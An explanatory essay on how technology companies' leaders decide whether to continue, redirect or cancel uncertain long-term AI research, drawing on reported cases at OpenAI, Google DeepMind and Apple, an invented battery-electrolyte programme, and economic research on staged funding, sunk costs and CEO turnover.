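# How a Company's Leadership Decides the Fate of Uncertain, Long-Term AI Research

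## What is a long-term AI research programme, and who decides its fate?

A long-term AI research programme is a set of related projects that pursue one technical goal over several years, with its own staff and budget. Google, OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies run such programmes alongside work on improving their existing products. A programme's horizon is the time its backers expect to wait for usable results, which for long-term work is years, and the results may never come.

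Some of these programmes succeed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decided in 2023 or earlier to make language models reason through a problem before answering. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, recalled in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that the idea was very unpopular at the time because the existing training methods were working well. All the leading AI companies now sell models that reason. Until such results arrive, someone has to keep choosing to fund the work.

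### Technical doubt and market doubt

A programme can fail because nobody can reach its goal, or because nobody will pay enough for the result. Technical feasibility concerns only whether the goal can be reached.

OpenAI has had a case of each. Its video generator Sora worked, but OpenAI shut the app down after it had used vast computing resources relative to its revenue, according to The Next Web. The doubt about the plans of Jerry Tworek, then a vice-president of research, was technical. He wanted to build models that keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. OpenAI's leadership rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, according to people close to him in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought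 the company's existing kind of language model was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. The decision does not seem to have depended on whether a model that keeps learning would sell. Pachocki was also comparing the two approaches, and a feasible idea can be rejected because another looks more likely to succeed.

The distinction matters because resolving each doubt takes different evidence. Suppose a programme's backers give it a 20% chance of reaching its goal and, if it does, a 50% chance of finding enough customers. Its overall chance of making money is then 10%. Two years of experiments can greatly change the first estimate without providing any information about customers.

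Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, described something like this separation in a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. For quantum computing, Google sets technical goals, such as a date for a stable logical qubit (the basic unit of a reliable quantum computer), and checks whether the team meets them. Pichai judges the market more loosely. He thinks "in some intuitive way" about how big it could be in five to ten years, assumes very fast growth, and weighs the option value, meaning the worth of a small investment that lets Google decide later with better information. He added that early decisions are easier because the first sums are small. This is Pichai's own account of his judgement, and outsiders cannot check how well it holds up when money or chips run short.

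### Who decides what

The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the overall budget, but it seldom reviews individual programmes. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who helped remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, said he had not told the board about ChatGPT's launch. Toner took one side in a bitter dispute, but if her account is right, a board could also miss a research team losing half its processors.

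The chief executive sets the strategy, appoints the head of the research lab and divides resources between research and products. One such decision can change the prospects of dozens of programmes without being about any of them in particular. Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 model had beaten OpenAI's on independent tests. Some chief executives also go into detail. Pichai spends an hour each week on computing power, with figures for each project and team.

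Finance chiefs have more say over AI research than their titles suggest. In early 2023, Apple's head of AI, John Giannandrea, asked for more chips, and the chief executive, Tim Cook, approved a plan to double the team's chip budget. The finance chief, Luca Maestri, then cut the increase to less than half of that, according to the New York Times report that 9to5Mac quotes. Apple replied that it met the request over time, according to Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple’s AI struggles*. Both accounts could be true, and for a programme trying to catch up, the delay may have mattered as much as the total. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, slowed data-centre spending in late 2024 because she distrusted the company's internal projections. Decisions like hers set the total computing capacity long before teams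 compete for shares of it.

The lab head chooses between programmes, sometimes with a chief scientist. At OpenAI, Chen and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen told Core Memory that the hardest decisions are about projects that "we just can't fund right now", and that the company communicates its priorities partly through how it allocates computing power.

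An executive sponsor is a senior leader who secures resources for a programme and defends it. The sponsor may be the lab head, the chief executive or the head of a product division, and the role usually isn't shown on the organisation chart. Current and former Google employees say access to computing power influences which leaders researchers there align themselves with, according to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

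The programme lead designs the experiments, picks the staff and decides which results to show senior managers. Leads control the evidence but not the resources, even when they are famous. Noam Shazeer helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from his own company. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026 according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The timing suggests that he left because of the cut, but does not prove it.

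A lead's strongest leverage is leaving or threatening to leave. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge executives at OpenAI and other labs, and whose skills are indispensable to the companies.

### Compute, staff, data and freedom to publish

AI research needs compute (the processors that train and run models), skilled staff, data, and the freedom to publish. Data is sometimes free. AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures from Google's London lab DeepMind, learned from a public archive that biologists had built over decades. But a programme that needs customer records or new laboratory measurements depends on whoever owns the records or pays for the laboratory.

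A programme can keep its name while losing its staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports, using figures from the data firm Zeki, that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors over the previous year, some to its Gemini models and others to fields such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion.

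Freedom to publish matters to scientists because they build their reputations on papers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened the lab's appeal. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. The publication rules can explain only part of that fall, since staff Nolan interviewed also named rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public.

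Executives can move compute faster than any other resource. Compute allocation is the share of a company's AI processors that a team may use. Processors that train an experimental model one day can serve customers the next. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and half for serving users, with a higher share for research the year before.

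Some claims on the compute pool are much firmer than others. Pichai calls Google's commitments to cloud customers "sacrosanct" because they are contracts. Big training runs come next. They need months of planning and dedicated hardware, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). Exploratory research usually has neither a contract nor a reservation, so it loses compute when demand jumps. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, the former Google researcher Andrew Dai told Bloomberg, and some people abandoned their work as a result, without anyone having to cancel the projects.

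A small cut can also do disproportionate damage, because a single programme often needs a minimum amount of compute to test whether an idea still works at large scale. Companies at the frontier spend heavily on such tests. Below the minimum, the programme keeps spending money but learns little. Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that researchers outside language models often had their requests for compute "credits" refused, or received too little to validate their work. Gan's economic model instead assumes a smooth relation, in which halving the compute for research that makes models more capable slows that research to about 71 percent of its former pace. That may be fair for a whole laboratory, but often not for a single programme.

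Chen rejected that picture. He said long-term, foundational research takes the majority of OpenAI's compute, with hundreds of bottom-up projects that extend beyond any single product. He and the Financial Times' sources may both be right, because most of the exploratory compute could go to new ideas about language models, leaving researchers with other ideas as short of compute as they say they are. OpenAI has not given the breakdown by research direction that would settle the question. Public pledges are not very reliable evidence either. OpenAI promised its Superalignment safety team a fifth of the compute it had secured, but half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it.

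How a company allocates its processors also decides who can keep an unpopular idea going. At Google Brain, Google's older AI lab, each researcher received credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips moved with demand. Colleagues pooled credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, so a few determined people could sustain a project that no executive cared about. Google merged Brain with the more top-down DeepMind in 2023. In a 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai listed "smarter compute allocation" among the gains from unifying the company's AI infrastructure. Individual researchers still have a pool, but it shrinks during large training runs. Dai says that people who want more now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. A laboratory can therefore drift away from long-term work without anyone deciding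 to abandon it, and the only record will be of researchers choosing their own topics.

### How a programme can end up

A company can keep a programme, as OpenAI kept its work on reasoning. It can also redirect one (executives tend to say "pivot") by keeping the people or the budget while changing the goal or the method. Some of DeepMind's AlphaFold scientists moved to enzyme design, which is fairly close to their old subject. Others moved to Gemini, which is further from it, and that kind of move comes close to ending the original line of work.

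Starving a programme means leaving it officially open without the compute or staff to reach its goal, and cancellation may follow. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's teams on Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. OpenAI later closed Sora and halted its OpenAI for Science programme. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said that the company lacks enough computing power even for a personal assistant and its coding product together.

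Merging a programme into a product group keeps the staff at work but changes who judges them. On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would replace Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind. The next day, staff learned at a company meeting that some teams were moving into corporate Google, according to two sources in The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Such a move can bring a programme closer to customers and steadier money, but it also puts the programme under managers who answer for this year's revenue.

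Finally, the staff may leave and continue the work elsewhere. Dai wanted to build models that understand images better, concluded that he would never get the compute at Google, and founded the startup Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin left DeepMind in 2024 to found ReflectionAI because they believed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and were not sure Google would pursue it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found a startup and suggested that working outside a public company allows choices that do not serve a company's purest financial interests. Anna Goldie turned down an offer of extra compute to stay at DeepMind, and says her startup has found about as much outside.

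These people all raised the money, though. The researchers who dropped their projects during Google's 2024 pause are much harder to find in the press, so the public record probably makes leaving look like a better way to save a project than it is.

### An invented programme, from approval to its third review

Suppose a company has 100,000 AI processors and doubles that number every year. (This is slower than OpenAI, whose stock of processors grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.) A researcher proposes a model that predicts how an untested battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside a battery, will behave. If the predictions are good enough, battery makers could skip most of their laboratory tests. She asks for 12 people, 1,000 processors and five years, and promises to reduce the prediction error on unfamiliar compounds to 10 percent by the third annual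 review.

The lab head ranks the proposal 20th out of 60 and has room for 25. If the chief executive had given research a slightly smaller share of the processors that year, there would have been room for only 18, and the programme would never have existed. The head of the cloud division, who wants chemical companies as customers, sponsors the programme and pays for the laboratory that supplies the data. The board approves the whole research budget as one figure, so no director hears about the electrolyte work.

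At the first review, the error is 25 percent against a target of 20. The lead could have hidden the miss by testing on compounds similar to those in the training data, and nobody above her would have noticed for about a year. She reports the honest figure. The lab head decides that a miss of five points in the first year means little.

In the second year, a rival releases a better chatbot. The chief executive orders a push on the flagship model, and the lab head reserves most of the processors for it. The electrolyte team loses its 1,000 processors for three months, and two of its researchers transfer to the flagship team because it has the processors. The sponsor lends the electrolyte team 300 from the cloud division, then takes them back when a customer's contract begins. At the second review, the error is 18 percent, above the target of 14 percent.

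That number is hard to interpret. The method may be reaching its limit, or it may have needed the lost three months. The lead can plot error against compute used. If the error is still falling along the same curve as in the first year, the shortage is a more likely cause of the miss than the method. A lab head who asks for the plot will probably keep the programme. Another, looking at two missed targets in a row, might reasonably close it and would believe that the technical evidence had decided the matter.

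By the third review the company owns 800,000 processors. The programme still has its 1,000, so its share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.125 percent, although nobody has cut it since the flagship run. Testing the method on the company's current models would take 4,000, so the team has had to use an older, smaller model, with an error of 11 percent. Meanwhile the sponsor has left, and the new head of the cloud division wants to sell to banks. Two battery makers have said they need recipes they can manufacture, which predictions alone will not give them. This is the first evidence anyone has collected about the market, and it comes when the technical goal is close.

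The lab head can find the 4,000 processors, switch the team to drug formulations, or leave the allocation as it is and let the programme fade. The chief executive can move the team to the cloud division, with a revenue target for next year. The finance chief can refuse to renew the battery laboratory, which would end the work whatever the others want. The lead has an investor's offer and four colleagues willing to follow her. If they go, the company keeps the code and three years of measurements, but probably has nobody left who can use them.

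## When should uncertain research be continued, redirected or stopped?

At its third review, the electrolyte programme could get its 4,000 processors, change its goal or wind down gradually, and a reasonable person could defend any of these. Calling one of them a mistake requires a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome. Economists have had a fairly good one since about 1980. It says that a company should fund uncertain research in stages, revise its estimates after each stage and ignore money it can't recover. The company should continue only if the next stage is worth more than the best other use of the same people, money and processors.

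### Paying to find out

Suppose a research idea has a 10% chance of being feasible, would cost $300 million to develop, and would bring in $2 billion if it worked. A leader who commits to full development at once can expect to bring in $200 million on average, which is $100 million less than the cost, so she should say no.

Now suppose the team can first run a test that costs 30. Feasible ideas pass it 90% of the time, and infeasible ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such ideas, 100 would be feasible, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 infeasible ideas, 180 would pass. So a third of the 270 ideas that pass are feasible. After a pass, development is worth a third of 2,000, or about 667, minus its cost of 300, which leaves about 367. The company has a 27% chance of a pass, so this is worth 99 before the test, and subtracting the cost of the test leaves +69.

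The whole gain from testing an uncertain idea in stages comes from being able to stop after a failed test. This is called option value, and it means that a cancelled project may still have been worth starting. *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, studied whether the US government should subsidise making liquid fuel from coal. It argued that the government should ask whether the fuel looked promising enough to justify another stage of research, rather than whether to launch a crash programme. On the paper's base estimates, the subsidy was worth continuing even if the fuel seemed likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. If the first stage then went badly and the government stopped, the money might look wasted, but the stage had been worth funding because the government could stop after it.

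*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives a rule for continuing projects that have many stages and whose benefits come only at the end. The rule uses the expected benefit, the expected remaining cost, and the standard deviation of the benefit (roughly, how far off the estimate could easily be). It takes a bell curve centred on zero with that standard deviation and averages only the values above the expected benefit. The project continues while that average exceeds the remaining cost. With 100 left to spend and a standard deviation of 50, an expected benefit of about 79 is enough to justify continuing. With the same amount left to spend and a standard deviation of about 125, an expected benefit of zero is enough.

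This rule assumes that uncertainty falls at the same rate as the remaining cost. If cheap early stages resolve most of the uncertainty, a leader should be more lenient at the start. If the uncertainty lasts until the final, most expensive stage, she should apply roughly the ordinary test of expected benefit against cost. A programme lead can therefore make a programme a better investment, without changing its goal, by testing its riskiest question in a cheap early experiment. This isn't possible for AI ideas that need a large-scale test.

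AI companies already develop their main models in stages, with smaller experiments before a final training run. Epoch AI says people often call these experiments "derisking runs". Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The rest paid for testing, but also for things like synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates are also little evidence of whether the companies are as careful with research that has no release date.

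### Why two careful leaders can disagree

The table shows how leaders would judge the same proposal if they agreed about everything except the chance of success or the discount rate, which is how much they mark down money that arrives later. In the last two rows, the payoff is eight years away, but the costs are still paid now.

| Leader's judgement | Develop at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, no discounting | −100 | +69 |
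| 5% chance, no discounting | −200 | −10.5 |
| 10% chance, payoff in eight years, 5% discount rate | −165 | about +11 |
| 10% chance, payoff in eight years, 15% discount rate | −235 | −30 |

In the last row, even a pass does not justify development. The payoff is worth only about 654 today, and a third of that is less than 300. The leader would be paying 30 for information that couldn't change her decision.

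None of these leaders has made an error. Five and ten per cent are both believable guesses about an untried idea, and a company that borrows at high rates has good reason to discount heavily. So when a new research chief turns down something the previous one would have funded, that alone is not evidence of short-sightedness.

With no discounting, the test is worth running if the chance of feasibility is between about 5.7% and 51%. Above that range, the leader should skip the test and develop at once. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019) derives a similar pattern for pilot projects that can run for as long as the company likes. The company should expand when the estimated probability of success rises to an upper threshold, abandon the project when it falls to a lower one, and otherwise continue the pilot.

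A cheaper test is worth running at a lower chance of success. If the test cost 10 instead of 30, the leader with the 5% estimate would gain 9.5 by running it. Tests may already be getting cheaper in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, as AI agents did more of the coding. But the company's stock of processors also grew over that period, which may explain part of the increase, and more experiments may not settle proportionally more questions.

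Suppose the leader with the 5% estimate takes over just after the idea has passed the test. She would not have funded the test, but the result raises her estimate to about 19%, and development is now worth about 83 to her, so she should go ahead. The same is true of a leader who discounts at 8%, for whom the test was worth −14 but development after a pass is worth +60. A successor who cancels a programme at this point because he would not have started it is making a mistake even by his own estimates.

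### Start now, or wait?

Sometimes a leader can postpone the decision. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) shows with two small examples that whether waiting helps depends on where the missing information will come from.

In one example, a project pays $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of being enough. Otherwise the project needs a second phase costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project seems to lose money. But the company can quit if the second phase turns out to be necessary, so starting is worth an expected 40 cents. Waiting gains nothing, because the company can learn how hard the work is only by doing it.

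In the other example, a project costs $3 now and pays $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal chances, whether or not the company does anything. Investing now earns 20 cents. Waiting and investing only if the cost falls to $2 earns 60 cents on average, so waiting is better even though the project is already profitable.

A doubt about whether a method works at all usually resembles the first case, and a doubt about the price of chips resembles the second. The distinction is less clear in AI, because a company can sometimes get the answer to a technical question for free from a rival's experiments. Denain and Wu note that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip some of the exploration. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Waiting is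 less attractive if rivals publish little or if being first matters a lot.

### The best other use of the same people and chips

The example programme is worth 367 after a pass, but the company should still stop it if the same people and processors would earn a net 400 on the flagship model and the company can't get more of them. The real cost of a programme is the value of whatever it displaces, which may be much higher than its budget.

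Processors can move to other work quickly when a company restricts a line of research. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments because early evidence suggested they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI did not report how valuable the replacement work was.

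Regular reviews force leaders to make this comparison. Mark Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that dividing up compute is one of the times OpenAI has to reconsider its priorities. Each research group ties about three to five big bets to the main roadmap, and its managers also get a flexible pool to use on ideas they believe in.

The riskier project is sometimes the better one to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a company choosing between two technologies that do the same job, so it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10%, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7, but the best plan is to try omega first.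 If it succeeds, the company doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. A company that started with alpha and saved 100 would stop there, without learning whether omega could have saved 240.

Starting with omega is only slightly better, 56.3 against 55.9, and at 12% interest the order reverses. So a small difference in patience can change which project goes first.

Weitzman's model also assumes that a new success replaces the old one. On that assumption, the early doubts about OpenAI's reasoning work made sense, because the old methods were doing well. But the reasoning models built on those methods, so the old methods' success didn't make the new work less valuable.

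### After a failed test

If the idea fails the test, the chance that it is feasible falls from 10% to 1.4%, because only 10 of the 730 ideas that fail are feasible. Going on to development would then lose about 273. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since an idea that failed once and then passed would still have only about a 6% chance of being feasible.

A leader who continues anyway might think the test was bad, but even if it revealed nothing, the chance would still be 10% and development would still lose 100. She might have been far more optimistic from the start, but to justify continuing after a failed test, she would have had to put the chance at about 59% initially, and at that level there was no reason to pay for a test. She might have learned something new about the method, or come to think the payoff is much larger than 2,000. Or she might have a private stake, such as a reputation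 tied to the project. An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell whether her beliefs changed or she has a private stake.

The 30 already spent on the test is a sunk cost and should not affect the choice, because the company has lost it whether it continues or stops. People find this hard to accept. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had finished 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just begun selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the rest of the money and finish. In another group, who imagined having spent nothing, only 10 of 60 chose to put $1 million into the same idea.

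Perhaps some of the first group noticed that $1 million would get them a $10 million plane. Arkes and Blumer ran the second version again with a $10 million budget and got the same 10 out of 60, but they never offered the $10 million plane for $1 million to a group without past spending. Their theatre experiment is cleaner. They gave discounts to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers, and those who had paid full price used about 4.1 tickets over the first five plays, against about 3.3 for those with a discount. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season.

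Past spending also seems to change what people believe. When Arkes and Blumer asked similar groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested gave an average of 41%, and the others 34%. So a leader who continues after a failed test may sincerely believe the project has a better chance than others think, and may believe this partly because of the money already spent. Psychologists call the wider pattern of putting more into a failing course of action "escalation of commitment."

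Past spending can be a legitimate reason to continue research when it makes the next step cheaper. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two oil companies that have each made a find worth 70. Searching one more stage costs 10 and has an even chance of raising that to 100, an average gain of 15. The company that has already paid for access to the next stage should continue, while the one that must pay another 10 for access should stop. For an AI company, access might mean reserved processors or an assembled team.

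*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) also argues that reacting to sunk costs is often rational, because past spending carries information, affects reputations, or leaves less money and time for anything else. *Mnemonomics* presents an economic model of investors who forget their original forecasts, so what they spent is a clue to how good the project once looked. A new lab head is in a similar position. If her predecessor paid for the test in the example, he presumably thought the chance was at least 5.7%. But his notes would be a better guide, and his spending is a poor clue if the programme was his pet project.

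In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Doody argues that it can be reasonable to continue something because of what one has already put into it. People reasonably want others to see them as competent, reliable teammates, and finishing what they started helps them appear that way. This may well justify a personal choice such as sitting through a dull opera. But when a company's leader continues a project for this reason, the leader's reputation benefits while the shareholders pay the 273. The argument is stronger for the company's own reputation, if researchers are more willing to join a lab that doesn't drop projects at the first bad result.

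### When redirecting is the best choice

Suppose the failed test left the company with a good simulator and eight people who know how to use it. Redirecting them to a more modest goal would cost 60 and have a 40% chance of earning 250, for an expected gain of 40. Stopping would gain nothing, and continuing would lose 273. Redirecting is the best option because the earlier work makes the new goal cheaper for this team. A new team would have to build the simulator, which would raise the cost to 120 and turn the expected gain into a loss of 20.

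If a new team could also do it for 60, redirecting would have no special advantage and should compete with other new proposals. If another team could get more than 40 of value from those eight people, the company should close the programme and move them. Switching the electrolyte team to drug formulations would reuse the model and the staff's experience, but probably not much of the battery laboratory's data, so the case for switching depends on how much that reuse saves.

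A company can redirect a project even if the original goal hasn't failed. Sonal and colleagues recall that 3M set out to make a strong adhesive, got a weak one, and in 1977 started selling it on paper as Press-n-Peel, which became Post-it Notes. Dyson's basic vacuum cleaner prototype was so promising that the company froze the project's more ambitious later stages. Both examples are successful products, and many redirected projects must have failed.

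### Where the calculation is weakest

Nobody can measure whether an untried idea has a 5% or a 10% chance, and the decision in the example depends on that difference. A leader can instead work backwards and ask whether she believes the chance is above 5.7%, which is easier to debate than an exact figure. The quality of the test is just as uncertain. If infeasible ideas pass 40% of the time instead of 20%, testing first is worth only 15, and at 50% it loses 12.

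When estimates are this vague, a leader may have no clear preference between two programmes. The business school IESE describes an argument by the psychologists Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie that sticking with an earlier choice can then be rational, because it gives consistency and stability. For example, if a lab reranked two equally good programmes every month and moved staff each time, it would finish neither.

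Roberts and Weitzman acknowledge another gap in their rule. It applies when each stage shifts opinion a little, and it doesn't cover research that shows nothing for years and then suddenly works. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being feasible and, if it is, a 20% chance of a breakthrough each year. After one year without a breakthrough, the estimated chance that the idea is feasible falls only to about 8%, and after five years to about 3.5%. No single review gives a strong reason to stop, and someone who sees only the latest year's results will learn very little.

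Expected value also doesn't show how often a good decision ends badly. Testing first is worth +69 on average, but the company loses 30 in 73% of cases, loses 330 in another 18%, and makes money in only 9%. A company with 20 independent programmes like this has about an 85% chance of at least one success. A startup with one programme will probably fail, and so will a research chief whose board judges her by a single result.

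These calculations leave out what other people learn. If the failed test gave other teams in the company tools worth 15, even the leader with the 5% estimate should have run it. Chen says OpenAI's failed bets still produce valuable write-ups. Competitors also get some of the benefit, which is why Weitzman and colleagues thought a private company might not build a pilot plant that would be worth building for society.

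Stopping can also break up a team that would be expensive to rebuild. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an outside discovery next year will make the failed idea as promising as if it had passed its test. If the team has scattered, rebuilding it will cost an extra 100. Keeping a few people on the problem for the year is then worth up to 10, even though developing the idea today would be a clear mistake. This works only if those people can stay competent without a full programme around them and are willing to wait.

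## Do leaders cause cancellations, or are they chosen to carry them out?

A chief executive who cancels a programme may have weighed its prospects carefully, or may have arrived with the decision already made. A board that wants a programme ended can hire someone who will end it. This selection effect makes the cancellation look like the new leader's decision, even though the board chose that leader to carry it out.

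Companies with new leaders can cancel research much more often than others even when the leaders have no effect on the decision. Suppose 200 companies each have an expensive long-term research programme, and half the boards are unhappy with it. Whoever is in charge, 80% of the companies with unhappy boards cancel, compared with 10% of the rest. Unhappy boards also replace their chief executives more often, in 50 of 100 companies compared with 10 of 100. Of the 60 companies with a new chief executive, 41 cancel (68%). Of the other 140, 49 cancel (35%). The rate is about twice as high under new chief executives only because unhappy boards are more likely both to replace the chief executive and to see the programme cancelled.

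If chief executives left at random, both groups would cancel about 45% of the time. Economists can't arrange that, so some have instead followed individual managers from one company to the next, and others have studied companies whose chief executive died.

### Managers who move between companies

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed slightly over 500 top managers who each worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999, for three years or more at each. They estimated each company's normal spending on research and development from its usual habits, size, profits and the year. Then they checked whether the gap between normal and actual spending followed the manager from one company to the next.

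Managers' R&D spending tended to carry over from one company to the next. If a manager's first company spent an extra 1% of its assets on R&D, the second spent an extra 0.65% on average. For buildings and equipment, the figure was only 0.05%, so R&D spending seemed to depend much more on the manager.

The second company may already have been changing before the manager arrived. Bertrand and Schoar tested this by pretending that each manager had arrived three years early, and the R&D figure fell from 0.65 to 0.09, so most of the change came after the arrival. That doesn't rule out selection, because a board could decide to spend more on research, look for someone who has done it before, and wait until she starts. They concede this in a footnote. They also write that they are not estimating the causal effect of managers, since companies never pick their executives at random.

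Their results suggest that the chief executive is not the main person to watch. Their model explained 78% of the variation in R&D spending before they added the chief executive's identity and 79% after. Adding finance chiefs and other senior executives, many of them division heads, raised the figure to 83%.

These last numbers are shaky, though. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, mostly got weaker results when they tried to replicate the study. When they then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked, the made-up careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones. This is likely because a company's spending often stays high or low for several years, so a variable marking any five-year stretch will explain some of it, whoever was in charge. The 0.65 is harder to produce by accident, because it depends on the same manager's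 spending being similar at two companies. But Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, concluded from their own data that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to another.

### Deaths and dismissals

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce separated chief executive departures that the company didn't choose, such as deaths, from those that the board probably brought about. Policies changed no more than usual after the first kind, but changed by abnormally large amounts after the second. If chief executives had strong personal preferences, replacing one who died should also have led to unusually large changes, upwards at some companies and downwards at others.

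Companies can replace a leader who dies suddenly without much changing, but this doesn't establish that boards decide and leaders only carry out the decision. After a sudden death, a board that liked its strategy will usually look for someone who will continue it. The test therefore includes few successors who wanted something very different, and it can't show what would have happened if boards had chosen them.

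Fee and colleagues also found that the changes after board-driven departures were larger where the company could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates. If any competent person could deliver what the board wanted, the depth of the pool shouldn't matter much. They interpret the result to mean that leaders have styles that cause changes, and that boards anticipate those styles when choosing a leader. On this view, the board decides the direction, and the leader it finds affects how far the company goes. Companies with many potential candidates may differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

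The invented electrolyte programme shows why it matters which of these happened. It lost its sponsor when the cloud division got a new head who wanted to sell to banks. Outsiders could not tell from these events why the company had chosen her. If it had already decided to sell to banks and hired her to do that, the programme was in trouble before she came, and another appointee would have dropped it too. If the company just wanted the division to grow, and she happened to know banks, a candidate who knew the chemical industry might have saved the programme.

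This research is also hard to apply to a single programme. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), an earlier version of the same paper covering 8,615 companies, found no abnormal changes in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability after leaders left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. A company could end a five-year research programme and give its money and staff to a different one without changing any of these four figures.

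Boards also often have no opinion about a particular programme. In an economic model called *Managerial Style*, managers have limited attention, so each learns more about some of the company's choices than others. The model predicts that in complex environments, managers will have a lasting personal effect even if an unbiased board with no preferred strategy picks them from a large pool. AI research seems to be a complex environment, so a new leader may matter a great deal to a programme that the board has never discussed.

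### What new chief executives cut first

Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, looked for something that new chief executives have in common, whereas Fee and colleagues had looked for personal differences. Their 2013 working paper covers 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 American companies between 1980 and 2009. In a chief executive's first three years, the company's annual investment rate was 6 to 8 percentage points lower than in later years. This rate is spending on acquisitions, plant and equipment as a share of the company's existing plant and equipment. The median company's rate was 24%, so the dip is a quarter to a third of normal investment, roughly the same as in a recession.

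Companies were also more likely to sell or close some of their operations under a new chief executive. In the year after the change, 21% did so, and by the eighth year the share had fallen to 14%.

Pan and colleagues also looked at which business units companies dropped. After the chief executive who had set up a unit left, the chance of the company dropping it in any given year rose by about 7 percentage points if it was among the least profitable tenth. The previous chief executive's other units were no more likely to be dropped than before. This doesn't fit well with the idea that new leaders simply impose their own tastes, because a leader with different tastes would probably drop some healthy units too. Pan and colleagues think the weak units were mistakes that the previous chief executive hadn't been willing to admit.

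The cycle was about as large at companies with a single line of business that promoted an insider as it was elsewhere. This is evidence against a more flattering explanation, that a new chief executive has different skills and sells whatever doesn't suit them. If that were the reason, these companies should show little change, since the new leader's skills already match the business.

These findings don't apply directly to research. All the units in the data had sales, so a pure research lab would not appear, and the investment rate leaves out R&D. A long-term programme has costs but no revenue for years, so it would look like one of the company's worst units even if it were on schedule. A new chief executive who cuts everything that loses money will end some good research along with the real mistakes, and the study doesn't show in what proportion.

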